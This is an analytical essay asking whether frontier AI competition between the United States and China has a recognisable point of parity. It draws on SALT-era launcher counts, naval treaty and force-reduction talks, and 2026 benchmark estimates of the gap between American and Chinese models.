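# Whether frontier AI has a recognisable point of parity between rival states

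## The parity pattern and the question it raises for AI

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit weapons that each could otherwise keep building. The parity pattern is the claim that a state behind in some capability refuses to negotiate limits until it reaches parity with the leading state, and then becomes willing. The standard example is the Soviet Union, which entered talks on long-range nuclear missiles at about the time it caught up with the United States. The claim now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China trails. If the pattern holds there, China will decline any serious limit on AI until it has caught up, and the prospects for an agreement will depend heavily on whether China can tell that it has.

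### Why a trailing state would rather wait

Arms limits usually fix forces at or near their levels when the agreement is signed. Suppose one state has 1,000 missiles, its rival has 300, and both agree to stop building. The rival gives up its chance to catch up, while the leader gives up only the chance to extend its lead. If the rival had waited five years and built another 600 missiles, it could have signed the same treaty from a far better position. Waiting costs money and prolongs the arms race, but as long as the trailing state is gaining, each year improves the terms it can get. The leader does better by signing early, so an early offer from the leader looks like an attempt to lock in its advantage.

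American diplomats in the 1960s knew that their offers could look like attempts to freeze an advantage. A 1967 letter from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in the collection of the National Security Archive, recounts a lunch at which its writer assured the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was not trying to do this. Chinese strategists have the same suspicion today. In *MAD problem* (2026), an article from The Economist, the arms control scholar Tong Zhao describes them as generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. On this account, China's experience of "unequal treaties" in the 19th century left officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second-tier status. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle"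 by which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks hastened the Soviet decline.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the trailing state is gaining. If the leader is pulling away, a freeze keeps the trailing state from falling further behind, while waiting leaves it worse off. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argues that China will not make an effective deal while it believes it can catch up and has no fear of reprisal for cheating. He therefore wants Washington to tighten export controls until the lead is so wide that Beijing would welcome even modest limits on American AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also starts from Chinese weakness but recommends American self-restraint. He accepts the parity pattern for the Soviet Union but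 thinks China needs to talk now, because it is behind and therefore exposed to pre-emptive American action. Both men think a state that is far enough behind, or frightened enough, may have reason to negotiate without parity.

### The Soviet case

The United States proposed talks on strategic arms in December 1966. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Soviet Union equivocated until May 1968, when it had numerical parity in sight. President Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that talks would soon begin, and in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, an ABC broadcast that same day, Bill Downs (1968) attributed the Soviet change of mind to the Soviet Union's new strength. The occupation of Czechoslovakia that August prevented the planned opening. When President Nixon took office in January 1969, he learned that the Soviet Union had achieved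 rough strategic parity, according to the State Department's official history, *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV*. The talks began that November, and the two sides signed the first accords in Moscow on 26 May 1972. These events fit the pattern well, because the Soviet Union stalled while it was behind and agreed to talk once it was nearly level.

### Three readings of the pattern

Three claims about parity are easily confused. Parity may be *necessary* for agreement, so that no trailing state signs before it has caught up. It may be *sufficient*, so that a state that has caught up will be willing to agree. Or it may only make agreement *more likely*, as one influence among several. The full parity pattern asserts that parity is both necessary and sufficient, but the Soviet case supports neither claim as firmly as the chronology alone suggests.

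An episode from 1966 bears on whether parity was necessary for arms limits. In *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023) recalls that on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to take first soundings on a package of limits covering both missile defences and offensive strategic weapons. This was nine months before the American proposal and two years before parity was in prospect. The American negotiator William Foster had little enthusiasm for a package. The episode shows a trailing state exploring limits early, but it does not refute the necessity reading, because a sounding is not a commitment and Soviet leaders went on opposing limits on missile defence in public.

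The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to fit to the parity pattern. The Soviet Union signed it while well behind the United States, and as Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), the Kennedy administration won over the Senate partly by arguing that the treaty reinforced American superiority. The pattern can still be defended because the treaty restricted tests and left missile numbers alone, but then it covers only limits on the forces in which a state is behind.

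A State Department account of the Johnson years attributes the Soviet delay instead to Soviet insistence on linking arms talks to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. If so, the talks may have coincided with parity partly by chance. The Soviet Union also had not caught up in every type of weapon when it agreed to talk. American intelligence analysts judged in October 1968, in the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), that it had "only begun to narrow the gap" in submarine-launched missiles. If parity did lead the Soviet Union to negotiate, the prospect of parity mattered more than its completion.

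It is also doubtful that parity is sufficient for an agreement, because a willing trailing state still needs a willing leader, and both need an agreement that will survive cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. Each side can secretly break the pause, and each relies on having time to respond once it finds out that the other has done so. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's work, and that source dries up as the two converge. If the same follower has as much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as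 much monitoring. The inputs describe a scenario and do not measure either country, so the exact figures carry little weight. The direction of the result still counts against parity being sufficient, because as rivals become more alike, the trailing one may grow readier to sign, but the agreement becomes harder to keep.

That leaves the modest reading, which has the best historical support. The chapter *The New Balance in Asia* says only that "Soviet consciousness of parity" helped raise Moscow's interest in the talks, and one case could hardly establish more. But this reading predicts little, since it is compatible with both a trailing state that signs early and one that never signs.

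The word "consciousness" matters for all three readings because a government acts on what it believes about the balance. A government that means to wait for parity has to know when to stop waiting. Parity that its leaders haven't noticed can't make them willing to agree, and an unnoticed shift in the balance can't change the odds of agreement. Someone could defend the necessity reading by saying that leaders refuse to bargain with weaker rivals, whatever those rivals believe about themselves, but that is a different theory with a different mechanism. The argument from frozen inferiority requires a parity point, an observable state of affairs at which a trailing state could judge that it had drawn level. That judgement could be inexact or even wrong, but cautious leaders would have to be willing to base a treaty on it.

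### Equality, parity and sufficiency

Parity is a rough balance in which neither side is clearly superior, so it does not require equality, or an identical count. Time's *Nixon's World* reported from a presidential review of foreign policy that, in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had 1,440 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054. The two states were unequal but still at parity. Both also had sufficiency, which means having enough of a capability for one's purpose, whatever the rival has, because each could devastate the other despite the Soviet lead of 386 missiles. A state can also have sufficiency without parity, since a few hundred well-protected missiles might be enough to deter a rival with thousands.

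(The nuclear term "sufficiency" has no connection with the claim that parity is a sufficient condition for agreement. The vocabulary is unfortunate.)

Nixon preferred the word "sufficiency" for both strategic and political reasons. In *The President's News Conference* of 27 January, Nixon (1969) argued that superiority would put the other side in an inferior position and give "great impetus to its own arms race", while parity did not rule out war, because wars usually occur when each side thinks it has a chance to win. Politically, according to Krepon, the Kremlin would never accept American superiority in the talks and American hawks would never forgive a president who renounced it, so the administration needed a term that neither claimed nor renounced superiority. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, said that sufficiency was "a good word to use in a speech" and otherwise meant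 nothing.

Packard was a little unfair, since the administration did write down criteria in June 1969. It wanted a retaliatory force able to deter an all-out surprise attack, forces that gave the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis, and defences against small or accidental launches. It also wanted to be sure that a nuclear war would not kill far more people and destroy far more industry in the United States than in the Soviet Union. That last criterion compares the two sides, which brings back something close to parity. Even the government that made the term "sufficiency" official still measured itself against its rival, although a state seeking sufficiency can in principle look to its own needs and disregard the rival's total.

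### The AI case in December 2026

The competition between the United States and China centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability at a given date. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest. Their Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Outsiders usually compare the two groups by benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score models, and the rankings can change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

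Chinese developers release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The American government also accuses them of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Both practices make it harder to establish which capabilities each state has.

Published estimates differ on how far China trails the United States. The research group Epoch AI, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites, put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, and McGuire puts it at eight. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", but he was speaking of chips, not models.

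Diplomacy so far has produced talks and a few shared principles, but no limit on how capable either side's models may become. The first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to Scott Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Singer sees better prospects now, partly because Chinese institutions have begun testing models for extreme risks themselves.

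In September 2026 President Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. In November they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, the same week that Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

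This record only partly fits the parity pattern, because China, the trailing state, has been the one publicly asking for rules. It does not overturn the pattern, because China has yet to accept a limit that would stop it catching up, and McGuire expects it to refuse one. He thinks China is interested in dialogue as a way to get better technology.

Whether China could recognise parity if it came is a separate question. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that in earlier arms races one could see who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, although the count didn't show how well anyone could use them. For AI, he finds so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among them.

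If AI has no recognisable parity point, the parity pattern could fail in two ways. China might hold out for a parity it can never be confident it has reached, and put off agreeing to limits for as long as the race continues. Or the pattern might not apply to AI at all, because it depends on states being able to recognise when they have reached parity. The Soviet precedent would then be no guide to when, or whether, China would negotiate.

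## Why launcher counts could mark parity, and where they fell short

In the late 1960s Soviet leaders had a fixed number to aim at, which few trailing states in an arms race have had. The United States stopped adding strategic missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. Those totals were public, and Moscow knew its own, so it could calculate how many more launchers it needed to catch up. The 1972 agreement left the Soviet Union with far more launchers than the United States, yet American experts still could not agree on which side was ahead.

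### How SALT I counted

In Moscow in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, which froze offensive missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. A launcher was a silo or launch pad on land, or a missile tube on a submarine. Launchers were a better unit than missiles because a state can keep spare missiles in a warehouse but can't move a silo.

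The *Interim Agreement* (FAS, 1972) defines an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based missile that can fly farther than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers, though each could finish those already under construction. In its letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that the freeze covered silos and unprotected pads, but not mobile launchers or launchers for testing and training.

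A protocol set a baseline and a higher ceiling for the launchers on each side's submarines. To build past the baseline, a state had to dismantle one older launcher for each new one.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 26 May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Sum of the two | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
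| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures come from the protocol, which both governments signed, but the agreement contains no ICBM totals. The Soviet Union had agreed to stop building ICBM launchers at a number that American officials had worked out themselves. The State Department knew the American number exactly but wrote that the Soviet one was "estimated to be about 1,618", including launchers under construction. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, also qualified the Soviet allowance with "by our calculations" in his Senate testimony that July, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (Van Cleave, 1972).

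Each side could count the other's launchers using what the agreement calls "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which let a state check its rival's forces without entering its territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The State Department read the parallel clause in the missile defence treaty as protecting satellites in orbit. Neither side had to change how it normally built or overhauled its forces, which left some weaknesses in verification. The American delegation stated that the rule on concealment applied to submarines being fitted out or berthed under cover. It also wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet delegation refused. The Americans could only declare that they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

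### Five conditions for a usable count

Launcher counts could mark parity because they roughly met five conditions. A measure of AI capability would have to meet them too.

1. The unit is discrete. Two honest people who count the same force should reach the same total.
2. The rival can see it. Each side can then check the other's total without having to trust it.
3. It changes slowly, so that a count still holds when leaders come to act on it.
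4. It stands roughly for strategic effect. Equal numbers are of little interest if one side's units do ten times the damage.
5. Both sides acknowledge it. They accept the same unit and roughly the same figures, so that one side's parity is not the other's inferiority.

A trailing state can judge the balance privately without the leader's acknowledgement, but it needs that acknowledgement for a treaty, because both states have to sign the same numbers. Acknowledgement also gives the trailing state more reason to trust its own judgement, since the leader had a strong incentive to dispute the figures and did not.

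The condition about slow change needs refining, because the American total had stopped changing in these years. Soviet planners were closing on a fixed number, and that is much easier to judge than whether they were gaining on a changing one.

### What the satellites could settle

Silos' main strengths as a measure of parity were that they were discrete, visible and slow to change. Digging one takes many months and leaves a large mark on the ground. Before satellites, American officials had feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, intelligence analysts had used early satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. By the end of the decade they were tracking more than a thousand.

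During the SALT talks the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, at some 200 a year by the account from FAS. An American count that was six months old would therefore have missed about 100 launchers, or a tenth of the force at most. Negotiators could live with that for the two and a half years that the talks took. (Six months is a good deal longer in AI.)

Even so, nobody could have named the day the Soviet Union caught up. Van Cleave put its ICBM launchers at about 1,040 when the talks began in November 1969, roughly the same as the American number. A leaked Pentagon count in Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* gave 1,350, which put Moscow well ahead, but it included missiles that the Soviet Union was still preparing to deploy. Finished silos are discrete, but whether to count unfinished ones is a matter of convention. The agreement counted launchers under construction,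 which is one reason its Soviet total is higher than the 1,527 operational launchers that American intelligence counted on 1 October 1972, in the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. The analysts thought that 120 of the 1,527 might be meant for targets in Europe.

Forecasts were much less precise than counts. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a White House staff paper that put Soviet ICBM launchers at 900 in 1968 and projected between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970. The low end would have meant rough equality with the United States, and the high end would have meant a Soviet lead of more than 400 launchers.

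The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that American forecasts of Soviet strategic forces had usually been too low. In a 1974 article in Foreign Policy, he checked 51 predictions by defence secretaries. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the true figure twice, and the top reached it only nine times. Wohlstetter was attacking the popular theory that the Pentagon drove the arms race by exaggerating Soviet plans. His tally is good evidence against systematic exaggeration in those years, but it is of little use for judging the 1950s, when forecasts were too high.

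By 1972, supporters of the agreement were defending it by projecting that without it the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years. Van Cleave called this a "curious reversal" of the repeated predictions that Soviet construction would soon level off.

Launchers could still mark parity, because that requires only a count of what exists. Forecasting errors matter more when a trailing state chooses between signing and waiting for better terms. To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, it must predict how both forces will compare in several years, and the best-equipped intelligence services of the period were poor at such predictions.

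### The submarine baseline

The ICBM totals needed little discussion in Moscow because the two sides were freezing what satellites could see. The submarine numbers needed more, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* for 25 May 1972, the day before the signing, records the bargaining.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers. They had already agreed that the Soviet fleet could grow to 62 modern submarines with 950 launchers, but not on the number of launchers it would start from. The starting number mattered because the Soviet Union would have to retire an old launcher for each new one above it.

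Smirnov said that the Soviet Union had 48 modern submarines, which at 16 launchers each made 768 launchers. Kissinger did not believe him. The Americans thought that the Soviets had 41 to 43, and Kissinger could get to 48 only by adding the boats that might replace the older G and H classes. He preferred a baseline of 740, roughly the number of missiles on all Soviet submarines, old and new. Adding the launchers of the oldest Soviet ICBMs brought the total to 950.

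The figure of 740 stayed the same through the evening, but what it counted changed. Smirnov accepted it only for missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, which excluded those on the diesel-powered G class. Kissinger put the excluded missiles at 70 and told Gromyko, "You don't have to confirm the figure". He then offered a compromise under which they would count only if the Soviet Union replaced them with modern ones, and the protocol includes a sentence to that effect.

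Much of this was about how the figures would look in Washington. When Smirnov tried to divide missiles by boats for him, Kissinger replied that "the arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard." He said he could defend the deal only if the two sides started from an equal base, and he liked a baseline of 740 partly because it had "a certain symmetry" with the American ceiling of 710.

The two sides also struggled to agree on a limit for silo width, although a good photograph was enough to measure it. Each side wanted to stop the other from enlarging its silos to take bigger missiles. They argued over whether to call a forbidden increase "significant" or "substantial", and then over whether to define the word as 10 to 15 per cent. Smirnov asked how they would treat an increase of 15½ per cent. The next day they agreed on 10 to 15 per cent. They never agreed on what made a missile "heavy",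 so the Americans issued their own definition.

The governments also disagreed about whose submarines to count. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, argued that the Western total should include the submarines of America's NATO allies, which brought it to 50 boats and 800 launchers. Nine of those boats and 144 of the launchers were British or French. The American delegation rejected the argument, and rejected it again when Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing.

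The Soviet government therefore acknowledged little in 1972. It accepted the launcher as the unit of counting, signed submarine figures that it had negotiated, and did not dispute the American estimate of its ICBM launchers. It supplied a full set of its own numbers only with the second agreement, SALT II, in June 1979, almost ten years after the talks began. The data memorandum in FAS (1979) lists 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers for the Soviet Union, against 1,054, 656 and 574 for the United States.

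### What a launcher left out

Launcher counts were weakest as a measure of strategic effect. When the Soviet build-up began, nearly every missile carried either one warhead or a cluster aimed at a single target, so counting launchers came close to counting targets at risk. Then the United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets.

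According to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, MIRVs would raise the Minuteman ICBM force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. The new Poseidon submarine missile carried ten warheads. The Pentagon's published estimate for mid-1972 was about 5,700 strategic warheads for the United States and about 2,500 for the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had more than twice as many warheads, even though the Soviet Union had 38 per cent more launchers.

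Those two totals cover slightly different forces, because the warhead figures include bombs on aircraft and SALT I did not cover bombers. The briefing notes list about 450 American B-52s and some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Adding these to the launcher counts cuts the Soviet lead to 18 per cent but leaves the American lead in warheads unchanged.

The agreement left out bombers because the two sides disagreed over what "strategic" meant. The Soviet delegation wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have included American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, but not the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened Western Europe but could not reach America. The American delegation wanted to count only intercontinental weapons, which would have excluded those aircraft. Each definition seemed reasonable but favoured the side that proposed it. A neutral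 definition was hard to find because America had allies and bases near the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union had nothing comparable near America.

Launcher counts also left out throw-weight, the total payload that a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were much bigger than American ones, so they could carry larger warheads or, in time, more of them. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, thought throw-weight was the best single measure of strategic power. He feared that large and accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could one day destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, describes a proposal from his staff that autumn under which each side would have had 1,000 ICBMs with 3,000 warheads. The Soviet missiles could still have lifted 3 million pounds against 1.7 million for the American ones, so the forces would have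 been unequal by Schlesinger's preferred measure.

American officials could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the 1972 balance without disputing the number of silos. In Kissinger's briefing notes, the line for officials was that in the most important respects, such as warheads, "we are now superior to the Soviets". Van Cleave told the Senate that the agreement "clearly does allow Soviet offensive force superiority". He also had a fair point about the future, because under the agreement the Soviet Union could develop its own MIRVs, while the United States could not build more launchers. The Soviet Union first tested a MIRV successfully in August 1973.

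The Soviet Union drew level in launchers at about the time they stopped being a good measure, partly because the United States had put its effort into warheads. A trailing state that chases a visible total may therefore catch up on a measure that the leader no longer focuses on.

Counting rules partly solved this problem by giving up accuracy about each missile in return for a total that both sides could check. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile in a silo carries, but they can observe test flights. After 1974 the United States proposed that once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type should count as having them, whatever it actually carried. Likewise, one submarine with MIRVs would make its whole class count. The Soviet side replied that existing means of verification were adequate, according to White House minutes from 1975 in the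 Ford Library. By 1979 the two governments had nonetheless agreed on figures for launchers with MIRVs as of the previous November, 1,046 American and 704 Soviet.

### From unequal totals to equal ceilings

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democratic defence hawk from Washington state, disliked the unequal totals. He could not stop the agreement, which only two senators voted against, so he proposed an amendment. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" Soviet ones, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009). The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*.

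"Levels of forces" could have meant warheads or throw-weight, but most people took it to mean launchers. The Baltimore Sun, in an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), wrote that the amendment made equal numbers of launchers the goal of the next round of talks. When that round opened in November, equal numbers of missiles and bombers were a principal American aim (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

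The administration called its goal "essential equivalence", but the phrase had several meanings. In the negotiating instructions of November 1972, it meant equal numbers of ICBMs and equal overall throw-weight. Deputy Defence Secretary William Clements defined it as equal totals, with equal rights to ICBMs and heavy missiles. For Schlesinger, it mainly meant rough equality in throw-weight, though he told colleagues that they need not be "meticulous". Kissinger asked in one meeting whether equality meant equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or equal ability to destroy the other's society. The Pentagon's historians call some of the later arguments "frankly confusing".

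President Ford also questioned the reasoning of his defence secretary, Schlesinger, who insisted on throw-weight but dismissed an extra 300 Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs as strategically meaningless. Ford answered that if he had the 300 missiles, he would like to take Schlesinger on in that debate.

Launchers eventually became the measure of parity because everybody could understand them. Officials had considered setting a common ceiling at the American level of about 2,200 missiles and bombers, at the Soviet level of about 2,500, or at around 1,500 after deep cuts. In October 1974 Brezhnev offered Kissinger 2,400 for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the extra 200 to compensate for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger thought this harmless, since American plans called for only 1,976 launchers and bombers and he did not believe that 200 more would give the Soviets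 a meaningful advantage. But he warned Ford that an unequal total would be hard to defend at home and advised him to hold out for numerical equality. Brezhnev was ready to grant the United States a right to 2,400 as long as it did not use that right.

At Vladivostok that November, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 launchers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The accord allowed the United States 424 more launchers than it planned to have. It set no limit on throw-weight, but Schlesinger was content because the United States was now free to increase its own. It also left open whether to count cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, and those two questions blocked a treaty for years.

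### Cruisers and soldiers

Two other negotiations help to show which of the five conditions matter most, because each failed on different ones.

In the 1920s Britain and the United States accepted that their navies should be equal but could not define equality in cruisers. The Americans wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and the range to cross the Pacific. The British wanted many smaller ones with 6-inch guns to protect their trade routes. A conference in Geneva broke down over this in 1927. Cruisers were easy to count because they are discrete, conspicuous and slow to build, and both navies published lists of what they had. But the two governments could not agree on how many small cruisers were worth one large one.

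In April 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would adjust each ship's tonnage for its age and the size of its guns. The United States had no finished formula when he made the offer, and it never agreed on one with Britain. The two countries nevertheless signed the London Naval Treaty in April 1930. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Britain 15, and gave Britain more tonnage in light cruisers. Total cruiser tonnage was set at 323,500 tons for the United States and 339,000 for Britain.

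The treaty also let the United States give up as many as three of its 10,000-ton heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. If it gave up all three, its total would come to 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's. The treaty therefore did contain a yardstick, which counted one ton of heavy cruiser as about one and a half tons of light cruiser. The negotiators probably chose 15,166 to make the totals match, rather than deriving it from a study of gunnery.

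In the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), by contrast, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact disagreed about how many troops the Pact had. The talks opened in Vienna in 1973 to reduce both sides' armies in central Europe. In 1976 the Pact reported about 805,000 ground troops in the area, close to NATO's figure of roughly 791,000 for its own side. If both figures were right, parity already existed and equal cuts would be fair. But NATO estimated that the Pact had more than 150,000 additional ground troops, which would give it a large lead and mean it should cut far more.

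Troop counts were a worse measure of parity than silo counts. In the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could differ over whether to include construction troops, internal security forces or soldiers doing jobs that civilians did elsewhere. Satellites could photograph a barracks without showing how many people slept in it. NATO insisted for years that the two sides agree on existing troop numbers before any cuts, and dropped the demand only in December 1985. The talks ended in February 1989 with no treaty. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe instead limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment that inspectors could count.

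Britain and America disagreed about the military value of their ships, but they reached a deal within a year of Gibson's speech. NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed about how many soldiers there were and failed to reach one in fifteen years. Two cases can't prove much, and the British and Americans had the great advantage of not expecting to fight each other. Still, the contrast makes sense, because rivals can compromise over value without either having to admit to anything. To compromise over a fact, one side has to accept a number it believes to be false and base its own cuts on it.

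### How much of parity was bargaining

The ICBM count was mostly a matter of observation. American analysts could see the Soviet force pass 1,054, although the date was uncertain by about a year and depended on how they treated unfinished silos, and no diplomat could have plausibly denied it. The submarine baseline was partly observed and partly negotiated in one evening at the Kremlin. The equal ceilings set at Vladivostok were almost wholly negotiated, since neither side had 2,400 launchers and bombers or any military reason to prefer that number to 2,300.

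Parity depended on the actual balance of forces as well as on what the two governments chose to call it. No negotiator could have convincingly called the balance of 1962 parity, because everyone knew the United States was far ahead. By about 1970 the Soviet Union led on some measures and trailed on others, and from then on a claim of rough equality was believable. Counting established that the two sides were close enough to make that claim. Political considerations then determined the unit and the ceiling, and pressure from Jackson led to the ones that were easiest to explain.

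A launcher count helps a trailing state less than the opening picture of a fixed target suggests. Soviet leaders could see from the count that they were no longer far behind, but not whether they were level, because that depended on how they weighed warheads, bombers, bases and allies. Smirnov told Kissinger that the Soviet navy thought its allotment "extremely small", given America's geography and forward bases. That was partly a bargaining position, but Semenov made much the same point in a formal statement that the submarine limits "only partially" made up for the Soviet disadvantage. He read the statement out again on 26 May, the day Brezhnev signed.

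## Measuring the gap between models with benchmarks

Benchmark scores are the closest thing AI has to a count of missile launchers. Anyone can look them up, and they place American and Chinese models on a common scale. But in October 2026 they supported two very different accounts of the gap. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that China's best models were only about 3 per cent behind America's, the smallest margin on record, following the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. On 27 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new edition of its main index, in which the leading American model scored 58 and a version of V4.1 Flash scored 32.

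Most of the disagreement among such figures comes from the choice of unit and the choice of tasks.

### The estimates of 2026

Some estimates give the gap between two models, which is the difference in their capability at one date, in points or odds. Others give the lag, which is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability.

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. According to Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026), the report compares scores from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The figure of 3 per cent comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, but China Daily does not explain what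 it is a percentage of.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American levels on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, applied a similar method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a lag from a second Artificial Analysis index, which is designed for comparisons over time.

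| Source | Date | Comparison | Trailing side is behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, as reported by Rogelberg | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, by users' votes | 39 points, or "2.7%" |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by China Daily | October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | about 3% |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
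| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, 16 benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Best open-weight model and best model overall, nine tests | 12 points |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model and best closed models | 93 days |

The Artificial Analysis and Raschka figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so China's real position could be somewhat better. Including American open-weight models makes almost no difference to the measured gap. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, tracked the lag on 17 benchmarks and found much the same trend from July 2024 onwards when they counted only Chinese open models.

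Estimates of the gap conflict even for a single model. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to match American models that were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker that uses Artificial Analysis's index, also put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag in its records.

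A lag can also change while both sides' best models stay the same. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag by Raschka's method was 64 days, the time since an American model had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

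### Percentages of an Elo score

Arena rates models with a version of the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. If the difference is *d* points, the stronger side's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The Next Web (2026) reports March scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. With a 39-point difference, voters would be expected to prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's 56 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

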